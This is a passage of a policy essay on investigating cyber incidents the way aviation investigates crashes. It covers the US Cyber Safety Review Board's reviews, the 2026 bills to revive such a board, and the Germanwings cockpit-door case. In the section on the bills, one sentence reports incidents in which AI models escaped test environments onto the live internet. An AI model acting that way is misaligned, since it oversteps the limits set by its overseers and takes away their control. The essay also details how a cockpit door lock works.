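Studies of share prices disagree about how much breaches cost companies. *Does Ransomware Make Investors "WannaCry"?* (2025) finds that share prices fell 4.4 percent, after allowing for wider market movements, when US companies disclosed ransomware attacks that disrupted their operations. *The Effect of Ransomware Disclosure on Stock Prices* (Biedova, 2025) finds no universal drop after ransomware disclosures. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint that covers many kinds of incident from 2012 to 2022, finds no statistically significant effect across the market after correcting for known biases. But The D&O Diary, a blog about the legal liability of company directors, discusses a study in which share prices lagged for a long time afterwards.

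These studies cover different incidents and periods, so they may conflict less than they seem to. But company managers could easily conclude from them that investors will forgive a breach.

In 2019 Equifax agreed to a settlement with US authorities worth at least $575 million, or about $4 for each person affected. It also paid its own repair and legal costs.

People whose data is lost may be harmed later and in ways that are hard to trace. A thief can use a stolen social security number years afterwards to borrow money in the victim's name. By then several companies may have lost the same number, so the victim can't show which of them was responsible. That makes it difficult to charge the cost of the harm to the company that could have prevented it.

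Victims of cash machine fraud at least knew which bank to blame. In *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015), Anderson says that in the case he worked on, 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million, an average of £1,000 each. That sum matters far more to a customer than to a bank. When customers complained, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives must have robbed them. Anderson says the frauds led to at least one miscarriage of justice.

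### Learning from attacks that fail

If liability stops companies from talking about attacks, they might talk more freely about those that did no damage. *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity "Near Misses"* (Bair, Bellovin and colleagues, 2018) proposes a Cyber Safety Reporting System modelled on ASRS, aviation's confidential reporting scheme. Companies would report voluntarily to a neutral body, and researchers and other companies could use the resulting database to see which defences work.

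In *Voluntary Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2017), Bellovin explains why he focuses on near misses. A report about a landing at Chicago's O'Hare airport is easy to make anonymous because so many planes land there. A report that someone used Struts to take 145 million people's data would identify Equifax, but many companies could report finding an intruder who tried the same flaw. A company that fended off an attack also avoids the question of liability.

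The 2017 preprint of the near-miss proposal also considers compulsory reporting, which would produce better data and make companies bear more of the costs that their poor security imposes on others. But a compulsory scheme would be hard to set up and might cost more than it was worth, so the preprint suggests a voluntary one, possibly with rewards.

Investors already reward some companies that disclose near misses. In the study that found a 4.4 percent fall after disruptive ransomware attacks, share prices rose by 2.87 percent when a company disclosed an attack but narrowly avoided disruption. This gives companies a reason to publicise near misses, but it also rewards them for luck. According to the study, the good news can hide the underlying risk, much as shortcuts that ended well reassured the controllers and pilots around Washington.

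The value of a near miss depends on how thoroughly someone investigates it. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds, a US company. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, stopped an intrusion and traced it to its own SolarWinds server, then blogged about its success. Knake and colleagues say the company missed the wider campaign because it didn't investigate in depth how the intruders had got into the server.

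FireEye, another security company, noticed a failed attempt to add a device to its login system, and more than 100 of its staff investigated for weeks. They discovered a spying operation in which hackers had broken into about nine federal agencies and 100 companies. Statistics would probably not have revealed it, since the failed registration would have looked much like any other.

FireEye's work would be hard to repeat for every odd login, so a reporting system needs rules for which events deserve attention. Two aircraft rarely come within a few hundred feet of each other by accident, but a company's defences block attacks all day. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, defines a near miss as any event that could have harmed data or services but didn't, whether or not a defence stopped it. Read literally, that definition covers every phishing message a filter stops.

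The invented company's 10,000 messages show how much the definition matters. Suppose its filter blocks 9,000, and 120 of the 1,000 people who receive the rest give away their passwords. A second login check stops 115 of the attackers. The other five get into the network, and security staff remove four before they reach any data.

| What counts as a near miss | Near misses in the month |
|---|---|
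| Any attack that could have done harm but didn't | 9,999 |
| At least one control failed, but no harm followed | 999 |
| The attacker had a working password | 119 |
| The attacker got into the network | 4 |

Knake and colleagues use the second definition, which still produces more reports than anyone could read closely. ASRS receives about 100,000 reports a year from all of US aviation. The obvious compromise is to count the 999 automatically and write up the four in detail.

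Van Steen and colleagues sort near misses by whether a person or a system prevented the harm, and whether they did so by acting or by failing to act. For example, a person acted to prevent harm in the 2016 Bangladesh Bank robbery. A Deutsche Bank employee queried a payment instruction that misspelled "foundation" as "fandation", which prevented further losses of about $850 million. The robbery was both a near miss and a disaster, because the thieves still got away with about $81 million.

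Luck can also prevent harm, as when someone is too busy to answer a phishing message or malware doesn't run on an out-of-date machine. Van Steen and colleagues think such cases are worth studying but warn that relying on luck creates a false sense of security. They advise companies to start with cases where a person or system took action. They leave open how many barriers an attacker must pass before an event counts, but they count an automatic block only if it was the last barrier or close to it.

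Even with an agreed definition, voluntary reports would not measure risk. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a New York Times finding that near-miss reports in NASA's database more than doubled in a decade, perhaps because flying became more dangerous or because people reported more. A similar database for cybersecurity would have the same problem, so it would be more useful for finding cases to investigate than for showing whether attacks were becoming more successful.

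### From one company's network to another's

Sharing a lesson helps only if it applies to the companies that receive it. The FAA can order the same repair for every aircraft of a type because they all have the same part. Equifax's network was unlike any other company's, but many companies ran the same version of Struts and needed the same patch.

A lesson from one company is harder for others to apply when the fault lies in how the company is run. Almost any company could learn from Equifax to keep track of its digital certificates, but each has to find its own and make someone responsible for renewing them. Even so, such faults recur in different organisations. Anderson describes devices that banks bought to protect their secret keys. These gave a warning if someone seemed to be experimenting with the system, but the banks usually had no software to pass it to anyone who could act. More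 than 20 years later, Equifax owned a device for inspecting encrypted traffic but had let its certificate expire.

Software makers can sometimes spare their customers the work of protecting themselves. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros, small programs inside documents, by default in Office files from the internet. Criminals had used macros for years to infect computers, and companies could already block them but often hadn't. The new default applied even to customers who had never heard of the problem, much as an airworthiness directive applies to a whole fleet. But attackers responded by switching to other types of file, so the change did not end the attacks.

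Cloud services make this even easier, because the provider can repair its own servers without waiting for customers. Woods and colleagues point out that software and cloud companies have the data to understand why systems fail and can build the lessons into their next products. These companies also have reasons to keep quiet about their own part in a breach. FireEye shared much about the SolarWinds intrusion, but according to Knake and colleagues, it didn't say which of its tools had failed to stop or detect the intruders.

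Anderson wanted makers of security products to take responsibility for how customers use them. He compared approving a device that few banks could operate correctly to certifying a Boeing 747 as a basic trainer. Under the rules he borrowed from safety engineering, certifiers would test whether people with ordinary skills could use the product, and customers would report every incident to both the maker and the certifier. The maker could then change the product so that common mistakes became harder to make. For example, software that renews certificates automatically makes it harder to let one expire, as Equifax did, provided that the company knows which certificates it has.

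## Investigation boards for cyber incidents

Software and cloud companies have little reason to publish their own part in a breach, so an outside investigator with no product to defend might reveal more. The United States tried this with the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) from 2022 to January 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 members of Congress introduced two bills to try again. The CSRB completed only three reviews, so it is a small test of whether the NTSB's method works on breaches, but a more direct test than comparing firewalls with seat belts.

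### Thirty years of proposals

Knake and colleagues trace the idea of a cyber version of the NTSB to 1991. In *Computers at Risk*, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, mentioned the NTSB and recommended a repository of data on security incidents. It hoped that researchers would use the data and that security staff could show it to managers who were reluctant to spend money on security. It also wanted to control who saw the details, because they would include specific flaws and actual break-ins that might help attackers.

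Public lists of software vulnerabilities later met part of the recommendation. Defenders can use these lists to see which products have flaws, but the lists don't cover how the Equifax intruders used one flaw to reach 48 more databases, or why nobody noticed for weeks.

Bellovin set out the idea of a board in a 2012 article, "The Major Cyberincident Investigations Board". Two years later, a workshop funded by the National Science Foundation devoted two pages to the idea, including its possible pitfalls. In 2016 Bellovin and Shostack told a presidential commission that people kept proposing such a board but nobody acted, and suggested investigating why. Knake wanted to attach one to a federally backed cyber insurance programme. Interest revived in December 2020, after the discovery of the SolarWinds spying operation, when Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos, called for a cyber NTSB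 in the Washington Post.

### What the Harvard workshop recommended

The workshop that Knake and colleagues organised at Harvard ran online from March to June 2021. They present the resulting 24 findings and more than 50 research questions as their own conclusions, not as a consensus of the participants.

Knake and colleagues conclude that neither a company's own staff nor outside firms can replace an independent investigation. They argue that most incidents never become public, and that companies usually disclose only what the law requires about the rest. A company that shares more leaves out whatever would make it look bad. They also doubt that companies would cooperate fully if they were free to refuse, though they allow that SolarWinds might be an exception because it was so prominent. They therefore think a board would probably need subpoena power, the legal power to demand evidence.

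They wanted investigators to name the products and security tools that had failed, which the industry avoids doing. An air crash report names the aircraft and the part that failed. Without similar reports on cyber incidents, a company choosing a firewall can't easily find out which ones let intruders through.

Separating fact-finding from fault-finding is probably the hardest recommendation to carry out. Victims will share more if they don't expect to be penalised for it, but courts and regulators must still be able to hold careless companies to account. Knake and colleagues expected the right balance to be difficult to find and left it to lawmakers. US law has settled the question for aviation by keeping the NTSB's report out of lawsuits for damages but letting courts use the facts.

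Aviation offers less help with what the workshop called the intelligent adversary problem. The NTSB can publish everything it learns about a faulty door latch because publication doesn't make the latch more likely to fail. Knake and colleagues expected attackers to "pore over" a cyber board's reports. They still wanted the board to publish as widely as possible, but accepted that it might have to restrict some sections or send them only through classified channels.

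### How the CSRB differed from the NTSB

President Biden ordered the CSRB's creation on 12 May 2021, while the workshop was still running. Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted the order and later sat on the board. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025) describes the board as only loosely modelled on the NTSB and lists what he would now change.

He thinks the biggest mistake was perhaps the board's lack of independence. The NTSB is independent of the regulators it criticises, but the CSRB was part of the Department of Homeland Security. It sent its recommendations to the department's head through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency. CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency all had seats on the board. Many companies saw the board as part of CISA, which they were supposed to call for help during an attack.

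The CSRB's members also had other jobs. The NTSB has five full-time board members and about 400 staff, whereas the CSRB brought together officials and people from the security industry for each review. The industry members knew the technology but often had ties to the companies involved, so they frequently had to withdraw. The deputy chair, a Google executive, took no part in the review of Microsoft. Greene wants the board to be able to add temporary voting members when members withdraw.

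The NTSB also needs outside expertise, but its party system excludes those who provide it from the analysis. The CSRB gave industry experts a vote on the conclusions and relied on those with a conflict of interest to step aside. Copying the party system would have let the board question a company and its competitors without giving any of them a vote.

The CSRB could not make anyone cooperate. Greene says relying on voluntary cooperation had worked reasonably well, since Microsoft took part, but another company could refuse. He would give the board a limited subpoena power, perhaps requiring approval from officials outside the board, and expects that companies would then cooperate without a subpoena. But a subpoena for documents would produce little if a company's lawyers had already told its investigators not to write a report, as many of the lawyers Woods and colleagues interviewed would.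 The board would therefore also need to question the investigators in person.

The order left the choice of cases largely to the president and the secretary of homeland security. It asked for a review of "significant cyber incidents", a phrase Greene now considers too vague. It named SolarWinds as the first case, but the board reviewed a software flaw instead. The department said others had already studied SolarWinds closely. ProPublica reported in 2024 that critics saw this as a missed chance to examine weaknesses in Microsoft's login technology, which the SolarWinds intruders had also exploited. An agency with the NTSB's legal duty to investigate would have found it harder to skip the case that led to its creation.

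### The reviews of Log4j and Lapsus$

The first review concerned Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. A flaw made public in December 2021 let attackers take over a server by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. Since programs often record what users type, entering the line in a login box could be enough. Millions of machines ran Log4j, and many organisations didn't know which of their programs contained it.

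The CSRB published its report in July 2022, after hearing from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. One federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j flaw. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. But it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and attackers seemed to have used it less than many experts had feared. The board couldn't be sure, because organisations didn't have to report such attacks and nobody had a complete count. The lack of incident data that the National Research Council had complained about in 1991 thus limited the first US attempt to copy the NTSB.

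The second report, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers and had broken into companies as well defended as Microsoft and Nvidia. They relied on simple methods. They persuaded phone companies to move a victim's number to a SIM card the hackers controlled, which let them receive login codes sent by text message. They also paid employees for access and sent people login requests repeatedly until someone approved one. The board recommended login methods that don't depend on text messages or passwords, and stricter checks by phone companies before they move a number.

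Greene thinks the board should not have reviewed Lapsus$, because security companies had already written a great deal about the group and the government had no special knowledge to add. He wants the board to examine specific incidents and leave general problems to researchers. He considers Log4j borderline by that test, but would probably include it because so much software contained the flaw.

Yet the Lapsus$ review resembles the NTSB's special studies of problems that recur across many accidents. A group that got into dozens of companies by similar methods is a reasonable subject for such a study. Greene's objection is stronger as a point about resources, since a part-time board that completes about one review a year has to be selective.

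### The theft of the State Department's email

The third review, the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, came closest to an NTSB investigation. In May and June 2023, hackers whom the board linked to the Chinese state read email that 22 organisations kept in Microsoft's cloud service. They got into the accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

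The hackers got into the mailboxes with forged tokens. When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature before it opens the mailbox, so anyone with the key can sign tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016.

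That key should not have worked, for two reasons. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. It also belonged to the system for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses, and should have been useless for government or company mailboxes. But in 2018 Microsoft had begun using one place to publish the information needed to check signatures for both kinds of account. Programmers on the email service later switched to that shared source and assumed existing software would check which kind of key had signed a token. It didn't, so the service accepted a consumer key for a government account. CrowdStrike's outage also began with one piece of code relying on something another piece did not provide.

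The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023 because its analysts had written their own rule to flag unusual mailbox access. The rule used detailed logs that Microsoft then supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. Victims without those logs had little chance of noticing the intrusion, and Microsoft had not noticed it either.

### What the board could and could not establish

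The CSRB concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors. Microsoft had changed its consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped changing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning that an old key was still active. In 2021 it had also connected a laptop from a newly acquired company to its network without detecting that the laptop was already compromised.

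The board found that other large cloud providers had protections Microsoft lacked, such as changing keys automatically. It also noted that the security industry linked the same hackers to break-ins at Google and other companies in 2009. Google redesigned much of its security afterwards. This is some evidence that learning from one attack can help a company resist later ones, though it doesn't show that Google would have stopped the attack on Microsoft.

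Neither the board nor Microsoft could establish how the hackers got the key. Microsoft considered 46 explanations, including that the hackers had a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it published the one it thought most likely. A computer in the signing system had crashed in April 2021, and the file recording the crash had supposedly included the key. Staff had then moved the file to a less protected network, where the hackers could have reached it through an engineer's account.

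Microsoft had never found a crash file containing the key. It admitted to the board in November 2023 that its public account was inaccurate, but it did not correct the account until March 2024, shortly before the board finished its work. The board's repeated questions prompted the correction without a subpoena. For six months, security staff elsewhere could have drawn lessons from an account that Microsoft could not support. The episode bears out the workshop's warning about companies that investigate themselves.

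The missing explanation also shows that breach investigators have less evidence to work with than crash investigators. The hackers may have taken the key two years before anyone looked for evidence, and Microsoft had not kept the logs that might have recorded the theft. Investigators of the Washington collision had wreckage and recordings from both aircraft, as well as radar data. Cyber investigators have only what the victim's computers happened to save, and an intruder may have deleted some of that.

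The board could still recommend useful fixes, because the email theft also depended on several other failures. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, a copy stolen in 2021 would not have worked in 2023. If the email service had checked the type of key, the hackers could have reached only consumer accounts. Not knowing how the key got out matters more for preventing future thefts, since Microsoft could not be certain it had closed the route.

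### What Microsoft changed

The CSRB called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and asked its leaders to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by telling all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, according to Greene. The company also tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security. In September 2024 it reported that it had moved its signing keys into hardware that protects them from copying and now replaced them automatically. More customers got the detailed logs at no extra charge.

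Greene gives the board much of the credit for getting Microsoft to change. He helped to create the board and advised its chair during this review, so he is not a neutral judge. Microsoft had announced the extra logs in July 2023, before the review began, and a wider security programme that November. In January 2024 it disclosed that Russian hackers had read some of its senior leaders' email, which gave it another reason to act. But Nadella's instruction came a month after the report, which suggests that the board did add pressure.

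It is harder to tell whether the changes made customers safer. In July 2025, hackers, some of them linked to China, broke into many organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, after the company's first patch proved incomplete. These flaws were in a different product, so the attacks don't show that the repairs to the signing system failed. They are consistent with the argument that attackers have other routes, but nothing suggests that these hackers chose SharePoint because Microsoft had protected its keys.

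### Whether the reports helped attackers

None of the three reports seems to have helped attackers much. Instructions for exploiting Log4j had been public for seven months when the board published its report, and Microsoft had blocked the stolen key in June 2023, nine months before the board finished. Attackers were already using the methods described in the Lapsus$ report. A careful investigation takes so long that defenders usually have time to fix the specific vulnerability before the report appears, which reduces the danger that worried the National Research Council.

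Defenders less clearly gained much from the first two reports. In September 2023, a month after the Lapsus$ report, hackers got into the casino company MGM Resorts by deceiving its IT help desk, and a similar deception helped others get into the British retailer Marks & Spencer in 2025. Companies could hardly have rebuilt their login systems within a month, but they had had time by 2025, and attackers were still succeeding with a version of a trick the board had described. US regulators did adopt rules against the hijacking of phone numbers in November 2023, but they had first proposed them in 2021.

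The Microsoft report had a clearer effect than the Lapsus$ report, probably because one company could make most of the changes, whereas the Lapsus$ report required thousands of companies to act separately. In aviation, the FAA can make the NTSB's recommendations binding, but no agency could do the same for the CSRB's. The CSRB therefore relied mainly on embarrassment, which works best on a company with a reputation to protect and large government contracts.

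Publishing a report would be riskier while intruders are still inside a network, because they could learn from it what investigators had found and which hiding places remained undiscovered. The board's fourth case would have raised this problem.

### Salt Typhoon and the end of the board

In late 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) began to examine Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese government hackers who had broken into US phone companies. The hackers collected call records and got into systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The companies were still trying to remove them when the review started.

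The board's links to CISA now made companies wary of the agency. Greene, by then a senior official there, found that companies feared CISA would pass on whatever they told it during the emergency. He spent much of his time assuring them that it would not. To his astonishment, they were more comfortable giving sensitive information to the FBI and intelligence agencies than to CISA, whose only job is defence.

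He now thinks the board should never open a review during an incident. An air crash is over when investigators arrive, but an intrusion can continue for months, and the same few specialists would have to fight the intruders and answer the board's questions. Waiting is also risky, as the 737 MAX showed, because the same weakness can do harm elsewhere in the meantime. In aviation, the NTSB can reduce that risk by issuing urgent recommendations long before its final report. A cyber board could do the same once it had enough facts, and leave its full review until the intruders were out.

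The CSRB never finished its review of Salt Typhoon. On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the CSRB. In its memo, the department said it wanted to end the misuse of resources. The administration repealed other cybersecurity orders but kept the one that had created the board. Eight months after the dismissals, it had not appointed any new members.

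A president can't end the NTSB in this way, because Congress created it by law. In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress for a law making the CSRB permanent and giving it subpoena power. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on the board in January 2024, recorded in *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), but Congress did not pass such a law.

### For and against bringing it back

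Four Democratic senators asked the department to restore the board. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports that they called it vital to national security and to dealing with threats such as Salt Typhoon. Their argument is understandable because private investigators work for individual phone companies, and without the board, nobody has a duty to tell the public how the hackers got into several of them.

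Republicans were more cautious than hostile. The Republican who then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee said the department's new leaders should decide the board's future, including whether a board was the best way to examine intrusions. Greene's account gives better reasons for hesitating. The old board discouraged companies from confiding in CISA, spent a review on a group that others had already studied, and had to work without members who had conflicts of interest. He thinks the administration could fix these faults. But someone who thinks private researchers already explain most incidents could fairly ask for evidence that a government board would add enough to justify the distraction.

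In the Microsoft case, private researchers could not have made the company withdraw its explanation of the stolen key, because they had no access to the people who knew it was wrong. This is a reason to reserve the board for incidents where a powerful company holds most of the evidence, which is close to what Greene proposes. He would also require that a review be likely to improve security and that it not repeat someone else's work.

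Australia has a Cyber Incident Review Board, set up under a 2024 law, which investigates major incidents after they end and doesn't assign fault. According to a Lawfare proposal for a US board on AI security, the CSRB inspired the Australian board. The Australian board first asks for information and can demand documents if a company refuses, and it leaves sensitive details out of its published reports. These rules match several of the workshop's recommendations, but it is too early to tell whether they work.

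### The two bills of 2026

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board that would investigate AI-driven attacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* connects the bill to incidents in which AI models got out of test environments and onto the live internet, and to complaints that the companies mostly investigate such incidents themselves.

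Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on 18 November with Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat. Their proposed National Cyber and AI Investigations Board would examine significant incidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
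|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Independent agency | Inside CISA |
| Members | Five, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms | Chosen under rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Evidence | Subpoena power | Rules on access to information |
| Opening a case | Major incidents in civilian federal systems and critical infrastructure | Majority vote, under published criteria |
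| Liability | The board could not regulate | The board could not regulate or assign civil or criminal liability |
| Near misses | Voluntary, anonymous reporting | No reporting scheme in the published summaries |

Markey's board is much closer to the NTSB. It would also examine failures of regulation and of the government's own response, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, and it would have to publish its findings. The NTSB was similarly free to put the FAA first in its finding on the Washington collision. A board inside CISA would find it awkward to criticise CISA. The ROOT CAUSE Act would repeat the arrangement that Greene considers the old board's biggest mistake, and companies would have the same reason to wonder where their information went during an attack.

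The House bill's wording on liability could matter a great deal, and news reports describe it differently. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board's reviews would not assign liability. Under that reading, a customer could still sue a company and quote the review in court. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* goes further, saying that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. This second reading is closer to the rule for NTSB reports and would do more to reassure the lawyers in the study by Woods and colleagues.

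Markey's bill, as ExecutiveGov describes it, combines subpoenas with public reports but has no comparable protection. If that description is complete, companies would have to hand over evidence that could then help people sue them, and their lawyers would have even more reason to keep things out of writing. Congress could fix this without completely shielding careless companies by barring the board's conclusions from court and leaving the facts available, as it did for the NTSB.

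The Markey bill's clearest advantage is its scheme for reporting near misses. Organisations and individuals could report events that might have disrupted important services or exposed sensitive information, much as Bair, Bellovin and colleagues proposed in 2018. The bill would still have to define a near miss and protect people who could easily be identified from their reports even without a name.

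The ROOT CAUSE Act directs its board to identify root causes. Knake and colleagues had advised investigators to look for contributing factors instead, and the Microsoft review supports that advice. A board that had to find a single root cause for that intrusion would have had to start with the theft of the key, the one step nobody could explain.

Neither bill had become law by late November 2026, and each will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which should help Markey's approach. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, that the president can veto them, and that bipartisan bills will probably do best. By that measure, the ROOT CAUSE Act has the better chance because it is backed by a Republican and a Democrat, although its board would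 be the weaker of the two.

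## Managing safety and security separately or together

While Salt Typhoon was still inside their networks, US phone companies hesitated to confide in investigators with links to CISA. Aviation deals with a similar reluctance among witnesses partly by giving safety and security to different organisations under different rules. Premise 5 in the case against copying aviation is that security must be managed differently from safety, and aviation's arrangements seem to support it. But managing the two separately also has drawbacks. In 2015, a cockpit door designed to keep out hijackers prevented a captain from getting back in while his co-pilot was crashing the plane.

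### Why aviation keeps them apart

ICAO covers accident investigation in Annex 13, security in Annex 17 and safety management in Annex 19. Annex 17 deals with deliberate acts such as hijacking and sabotage. Annex 13 requires an accident investigator who suspects such an act to make sure the security authorities know.

In the United States, NTSB investigations normally have priority over those of other federal agencies. If the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, concludes that someone may have caused a crash intentionally, the NTSB must give priority to the FBI. Congress added this rule in 2000, according to govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, but left the NTSB free to continue its own investigation. Knake and colleagues slightly overstate the separation when they describe crime and terrorism as outside the NTSB's remit.

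Investigators can't always tell at first whether an event was an accident or an attack. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, killing 230 people, the FBI spent 16 months investigating whether a bomb or missile was responsible and found no evidence of a crime. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had ignited, most likely because of an electrical fault, and the FAA later required airlines to make such vapour less flammable. If only the FBI had investigated, the danger from fuel vapour might have remained.

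Safety and security are managed separately partly because prosecutors want to establish who is guilty, while safety investigators want people to admit mistakes. The FAA's immunity for pilots who report their own errors does not cover crimes. If one office handled both, a pilot who honestly reported an error could not be sure which kind of inquiry would follow.

Secrecy is another reason. The NTSB publishes its reports free online for any airline to use. Security officials hold back much of what they know because a list of gaps in airport screening would help attackers. ICAO publishes Annex 17 but restricts access to its detailed security manual.

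Legal requirements also differ between the two fields. Menon and Vidalis contrast the safety principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable with cybersecurity rules that require "appropriate and proportionate" measures. The second standard gives each organisation more freedom to decide how much risk to accept. They add that security law puts more emphasis on detection and forensics, because a breach can continue unnoticed while an accident is usually visible at once.

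### Where the two aims conflict

The standard example of a conflict between safety and security is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people inside during a fire. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to compare 14 methods of analysing safety and security together.

Designers also have to decide what an electric lock does when the power fails. A *fail-safe* lock opens so that people can escape, and a *fail-secure* lock stays shut so that thieves can't get in. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* (2014) describes a building that uses both, with office doors that open and safes that stay locked. This works because the people and the secret documents are behind different doors. It doesn't help with a single door that has to let some people through and stop others, such as a cockpit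 door.

Software updates cause a similar conflict. Slow approval makes a faulty update less likely, but it also gives attackers more time to use a known flaw. Equifax's 48-hour deadline for patching Struts was too long to keep the first intruders out. The 737 MAX, by contrast, stayed on the ground for about 20 months while Boeing changed its software and regulators checked the result and much else. No regulator would let an airline install new flight-control software within 48 hours, because a faulty update can cause widespread failures, as it did in the CrowdStrike outage.

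Safety and security also conflict over when to publish a defect. A safety investigator wants every operator to hear about it immediately, while a security team may prefer to wait for the fix.

Many measures help with both safety and security, though. In 2017 the malware NotPetya spread from the Ukrainian office of the shipping company Maersk through the rest of its network, costing $200 million to $300 million. Fiebig argues that dividing the network by country would have confined the damage to Ukraine. Such a division could also limit the damage from a faulty update. Maersk rebuilt much of its login system from the copy at one office, which had escaped the malware only because a power failure had taken it offline.

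### The locked door on Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its two recorders. According to its report, *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the captain left the cockpit at about 10:30 local time, with the aircraft cruising at 38,000 feet. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest available setting.

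The aircraft began a steady descent towards the French Alps. Air traffic controllers in Marseille called the crew eleven times and got no answer. Four minutes after the captain had left, someone outside pressed the buzzer to get back in. Calls on the cabin telephone followed, then knocking and violent blows on the cockpit door. At 10:41 the aircraft hit a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, the co-pilot had also selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while the captain was out, though that did not affect the aircraft's path.

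The cockpit door was built to resist bullets and forced entry. Anyone who wanted to come in entered a code on a keypad, which sounded a buzzer, and a pilot could then unlock the door with a switch. If both pilots were unconscious, the crew could enter an emergency code. The buzzer would sound for 15 seconds, and if nobody inside responded, the door would unlock for five seconds. But a pilot who suspected a hijacker could move the switch to "lock", which disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could do so again when the time ran out.

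Regulators had required such doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A US team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants assessed the safety risks of a stronger door and judged them small compared with the risk of another hijacking. The emergency code was provided in case pilots collapsed. According to the BEA, nobody fully considered a threat from a pilot, either then or when regulators later refined the rules.

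There had been a warning in November 2013, when a captain of the Mozambican airline LAM, alone in the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend into the ground in Namibia while someone knocked on the door. Thirty-three people died. Yet a locked door can also protect passengers from a pilot. In 2012 a JetBlue captain who had become incoherent left the cockpit, then ran back and tried to enter his code, but didn't get in. Passengers restrained him, and the first officer landed safely.

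Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European regulator, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant could then open the door for a pilot. The BEA saw the benefit but warned that letting another person into the cockpit might create new security risks. It also pointed out that pilots had crashed aircraft deliberately with a colleague beside them. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017.

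The BEA considered several new door designs, such as a fingerprint reader for the crew or a reinforced door placed behind the toilet so that pilots would not have to leave the secure area. It recommended none of them, because each either weakened security or added cost for little or no security benefit. It also considered an attack from the cabin a greater threat than another suicide. That judgement is disputable, but the BEA at least set out both risks before choosing.

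### A crime with safety lessons

The Germanwings crash was a security failure under the definition based on intent, because the co-pilot meant to crash. As soon as the voice recording suggested this, the BEA had to pass its evidence to the judicial authorities. European law let it continue its own investigation, and most of what it learned was about why a sick pilot was still flying.

The co-pilot had suffered from severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if the depression returned. From December 2014 he consulted several doctors. One diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash and recommended hospital treatment. None of the doctors told the authorities, and he told neither his employer nor an aviation doctor.

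He had financial reasons to keep quiet. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and if he had become permanently unfit to fly, his insurance would have made a single payment of €58,799 and covered none of his lost salary. German doctors could be imprisoned for breaking confidentiality, and the exception for imminent danger was vague. The BEA therefore made 11 recommendations on topics including medical checks, loss of income, clearer rules for doctors and peer support for pilots.

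These remedies apply just culture to illness. Investigators who looked only for the culprit would have found him within days and might have missed these remedies. The remedies might not have stopped this co-pilot, whose illness probably affected his judgement, but they could encourage other pilots to ask for help earlier.

The BEA also found that a common limit on medical risk does not work when a pilot acts deliberately. Aviation medicine commonly accepts a pilot whose chance of becoming incapacitated is no more than 1 percent a year, because a second pilot can take over. The second pilot cannot do that if the first has locked them out. For mental disorders that could lead a pilot to endanger the aircraft deliberately, the BEA suggested a target at least 100 times stricter, 0.01 percent, though it doubted that doctors could achieve this.

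Its report is also unusually open about a security device, explaining how long each setting of the door lock lasts and what happens to the lock if the power fails. These details are available to other crews and airlines that need to understand the door, but also to anyone planning to get through one.

### An attack on a plant's safety system

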